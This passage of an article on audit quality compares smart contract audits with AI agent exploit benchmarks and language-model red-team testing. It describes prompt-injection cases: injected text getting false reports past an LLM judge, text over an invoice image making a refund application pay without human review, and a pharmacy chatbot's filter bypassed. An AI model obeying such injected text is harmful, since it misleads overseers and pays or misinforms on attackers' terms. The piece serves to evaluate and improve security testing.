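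An early comment in the source code warned that the rounding was safe only while nobody overrode the scaling factor, but a later version left out the warning. Compilers and scanners don't enforce comments, so the developers could break this condition without being alerted.

Both firms had reputations to defend when they published these accounts, but OpenZeppelin names the commits and dates, so outsiders can check what it covered. Brener and colleagues conclude that clients should keep an auditor permanently involved as the code changes. OpenZeppelin would like to sell that service, but the conclusion fits the facts, since the "four audit firms" had different scopes.

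Balancer also provides evidence in favour of audits. Trail of Bits' *Balancer v3* (2024) reports 21 findings from a six-week review of the exchange's next version. Three were high-severity, and each could have let an attacker drain the central vault. These three would not appear in a study of losses, because the auditors found them first.

### Can AI agents find the flaws instead?

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic's fellowship programme, published SCONE-bench, a set of 405 smart contracts that attackers had exploited since 2020. For each contract, an agent receives the source code and a copy of the blockchain at a chosen point in its history, and has one hour to attempt an exploit. It succeeds if it gains at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's currency. Ten models together exploited 207 of the contracts.

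A model's training data may include descriptions of old attacks, so the researchers looked separately at contracts that were attacked after each model's training data ended. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, exploited 13 of 20 such contracts with up to eight tries at each.

Two agents also searched 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in simulation. In one contract, a function that the developers had meant only for calculations gave extra tokens to anyone who used it. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, which leaves an average profit of $109 per flaw. That is a poor return, but a real attacker used the second flaw to take about $1,000 four days after the agents found it.

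Cheng, Lucas and colleagues reran the test in May 2026 with 12 newer attacks (*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, 2026). Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12, again with eight tries at each. Anthropic was testing its own model, and the sample is so small that a model with a true success rate of 78% would still get 12 out of 12 about one time in twenty.

EVMbench, which OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released in February 2026, also tests whether agents can find and repair flaws, using 120 flaws from 40 audits. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*, the best agent found 45.6% of the flaws, while another exploited 72% and repaired 41.5%. TechInformed's *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench to test AI agents on smart contracts* notes that the exploit and repair tests used smaller sets, so these percentages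 don't all cover the same flaws. It also notes that some agents stopped looking after finding one flaw.

OpenZeppelin (2026) objected that the models had probably seen many of the audit reports in training. It also argued that at least four of the benchmark's "high severity" flaws aren't exploitable. One is listed as letting a user cancel the same order twice and collect two refunds, but the second cancellation would fail because the first erases the address of the order's owner, and the contract rejects any order without one. OpenZeppelin competes with automated auditors and is developing its own AI tools, but anyone who reads Solidity can check its objection to this flaw against the code.

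Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, added 22 real attacks that happened after mid-February 2026, too late for any of the tested models to have learned about them. The best agent found the flaw in 13 of 20 graded cases. Five agents then tried to exploit all 22 contracts, with six hours for each, and failed in all 110 attempts. (Zhou works for BlockSec, a blockchain security firm, and Peng did the research as an intern there.)

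That result is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 12 out of 12. The models and attacks were different, but the funds and tools given to the agents probably mattered too. In the original SCONE-bench, each agent started with a million units of the blockchain's currency and had a tool for finding the best trading route. The agents in the BlockSec study had to prepare the tokens for the attack themselves. A claim that "AI can exploit 70% of contracts" therefore means little without a description of the funds and tools the agent had.

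The largest of these tests, *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026), used 541 past attacks. The best agent, which ran GPT-5.5, scored 37.5% at finding flaws. When given the flawed function and the type of flaw, it captured an average of 43.7% of the original attackers' profit. Many of the attacks are old enough that they could be in the models' training data.

The same agent repaired 23.4% of the flaws it was given. A repair counted only if the original attack failed and ordinary transactions still worked. Gemini 3.1 Pro's repairs blocked the attack in 98.9% of cases, but only 1.1% also let ordinary transactions through, so most of its repairs broke the contracts.

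Stronger models have come out since, so these scores may already be too low. They also leave out part of the auditor's work, because the benchmarks reward flaws found but, as Peng and colleagues point out, don't penalise false alarms. An agent that reports 13 real flaws and 300 imaginary ones gets the same score as one that reports only the 13. Peng and colleagues suggest using agents for a first pass, with human auditors checking the results and looking for flaws specific to the product, which seems about right for now.

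### Why a blockchain suits automated attackers

An agent that attacks a copy of a blockchain can send a transaction and immediately tell from its new balance whether the attack worked. If it failed, the agent can reset the copy and try something else. No person has to judge the result, so the agent can continue for hours without help, and researchers can score hundreds of runs overnight.

Finding flaws is harder to score than exploiting them because the agent describes each flaw in ordinary language. EVMbench uses another model to judge whether the description matches a known flaw. Peng and colleagues tested this judge on 120 incorrect reports, after adding text to each claiming that its findings were correct. The judge accepted four, so even smart contract audits can have a small prompt-injection problem.

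The shop could automate its refund tests in the same way, but someone would first have to build a realistic copy of the assistant.

### What firms disclose about language-model tests

Kroll, a large consulting firm, carried out more than 100 assessments of products with generative AI components in 2025. Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the firm's testers "frequently" found prompt injection. One client was a retailer whose application checked photographs of receipts and paid refunds automatically. The testers put text over the image of an invoice, and the application approved the refund at once instead of sending it to a person for review. They also got past a filter in an online pharmacy's chatbot and made the chatbot give wrong information about drugs.

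These cases confirm that the threats to the imaginary shop occur in real products. They are much weaker evidence of how well the audits work. Kroll sells the tests and chose the examples, and its clients are companies willing to pay for testing. "Frequently" could mean a third of the assessments or nearly all of them. Kroll doesn't say what share of the findings were severe or what share clients fixed.

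A repair rate could also mislead if it counted only the flaws that were retested. Suppose a firm reports 100 serious flaws, clients pay to have 40 of them retested, and the firm confirms that 32 were repaired. It could advertise a repair rate of 80%, although it has confirmed repairs for only 32% of the flaws it reported.

In January 2025, Microsoft's red team published lessons and case studies from testing more than 100 of the company's generative AI products. The collection was unusually large for its time, but the testers worked for Microsoft and didn't report failure or repair rates.

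Even a reliable count of prompt injections would be a poor measure of the testers' skill. In public competitions, attackers have defeated every model they were given, so a firm that finds one injection may have done no more than most firms could. It would be more useful to know how often a firm finds a missing ownership check in an order lookup, or a web address that forwards stolen data.

### Who pays, and who reads the report

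In both trades, the client chooses and pays the auditor and sets the scope. An auditor who wants more work from the client has some reason to accept a narrow scope or soften a finding. The client may mainly want a document to show users or corporate customers. Testing firms also profit when companies worry about attacks, so they have a reason to exaggerate the danger in public and perhaps to reassure the client in private.

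Contract auditors face a stronger check on these incentives because many of their reports are public. After an attack, anyone can look up who reviewed the code and what they wrote. OpenZeppelin had to explain its Balancer audits within days. If the shop's assistant leaks customer data, the public may never hear about it or learn which firm tested the assistant.

Clients also have better reasons to keep language-model reports private than contract reports. Publishing the details of a re-entry flaw does little harm once the developer has fixed it, but a prompt injection that still works one time in a hundred after a fix remains useful to attackers. A full report may also reveal the system prompt and the company's internal rules. Trail of Bits published its Comet exploits ten months after the audit, and most firms disclose less. The public contract reports aren't a fair sample either, because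 clients may decline to publish embarrassing ones.

Since buyers can rarely compare reports, they need other ways to judge a firm. The OWASP guide that warns against "jailbreak-only" offers, *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming*, covers both testing services and automated tools. The project also thanks eight new sponsors in its announcement (OWASP, 2026), and several of them sell AI security products. The sponsors benefit if more companies decide they need testing. That doesn't make the criteria wrong, and the project publishes its work openly after peer review, but a buyer could add a request of its own, such as a redacted report on a similar product with its retest results.

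### How could anyone measure an audit's quality?

A direct method is to plant flaws and see how many the auditors find. Researchers could build ten copies of the shop's assistant, put a different mix of flaws in each, and hire firms that don't know about the experiment. They would have to count false alarms as well. Luck would affect the results for flaws that appear only in some runs.

SCONE-bench, EVMbench and CyberChainBench closely resemble this design because the researchers knew the flaws beforehand. But these benchmarks tested software agents on contracts, not firms on whole products.

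A second method is to give two teams the same target without letting them talk. If the first team finds n₁ flaws, the second finds n₂, and m flaws are on both lists, an estimate of the total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose two teams audit the same application and find 12 and 10 flaws, with 6 in common. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all flaws, which puts the total at about 20. Together the teams found 16, so they both missed about four. This estimate of missed flaws is too low if both teams work from the same OWASP list, because they will tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones.

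Groce and colleagues compared three firms, but each firm had audited different contracts, so the comparison can't show what any of them missed. Public contests come closer to the two-team design, because the judges already have to decide which reports describe the same flaw. For the shop's assistant, the researchers would first need a rule for when two attacks count as one flaw. Two differently worded delivery notes that both trigger a refund should probably count as one.

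The remaining method is to match incidents to earlier audit reports. For each attack, researchers would establish whether anyone had audited the product, whether the flaw was in scope, whether the auditors reported it, and whether the client acted on the report. The accounts of the Balancer attack do this for one incident. Researchers could do the same for hundreds of contracts, because the attacks and many of the reports are public. They would have to include audited contracts that nobody broke into, and compare contracts that hold similar amounts of money. Otherwise, audits might seem to increase the risk of theft, because contracts that hold more money are more likely to be both audited and attacked.

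For language-model applications, outsiders can't do much of this matching yet, because few reports are public and the incident databases that OWASP used miss an unknown share of attacks. An insurer that covered many such products could require both the audit report and prompt notice of any loss, and could then use them to find out which audits had worked.
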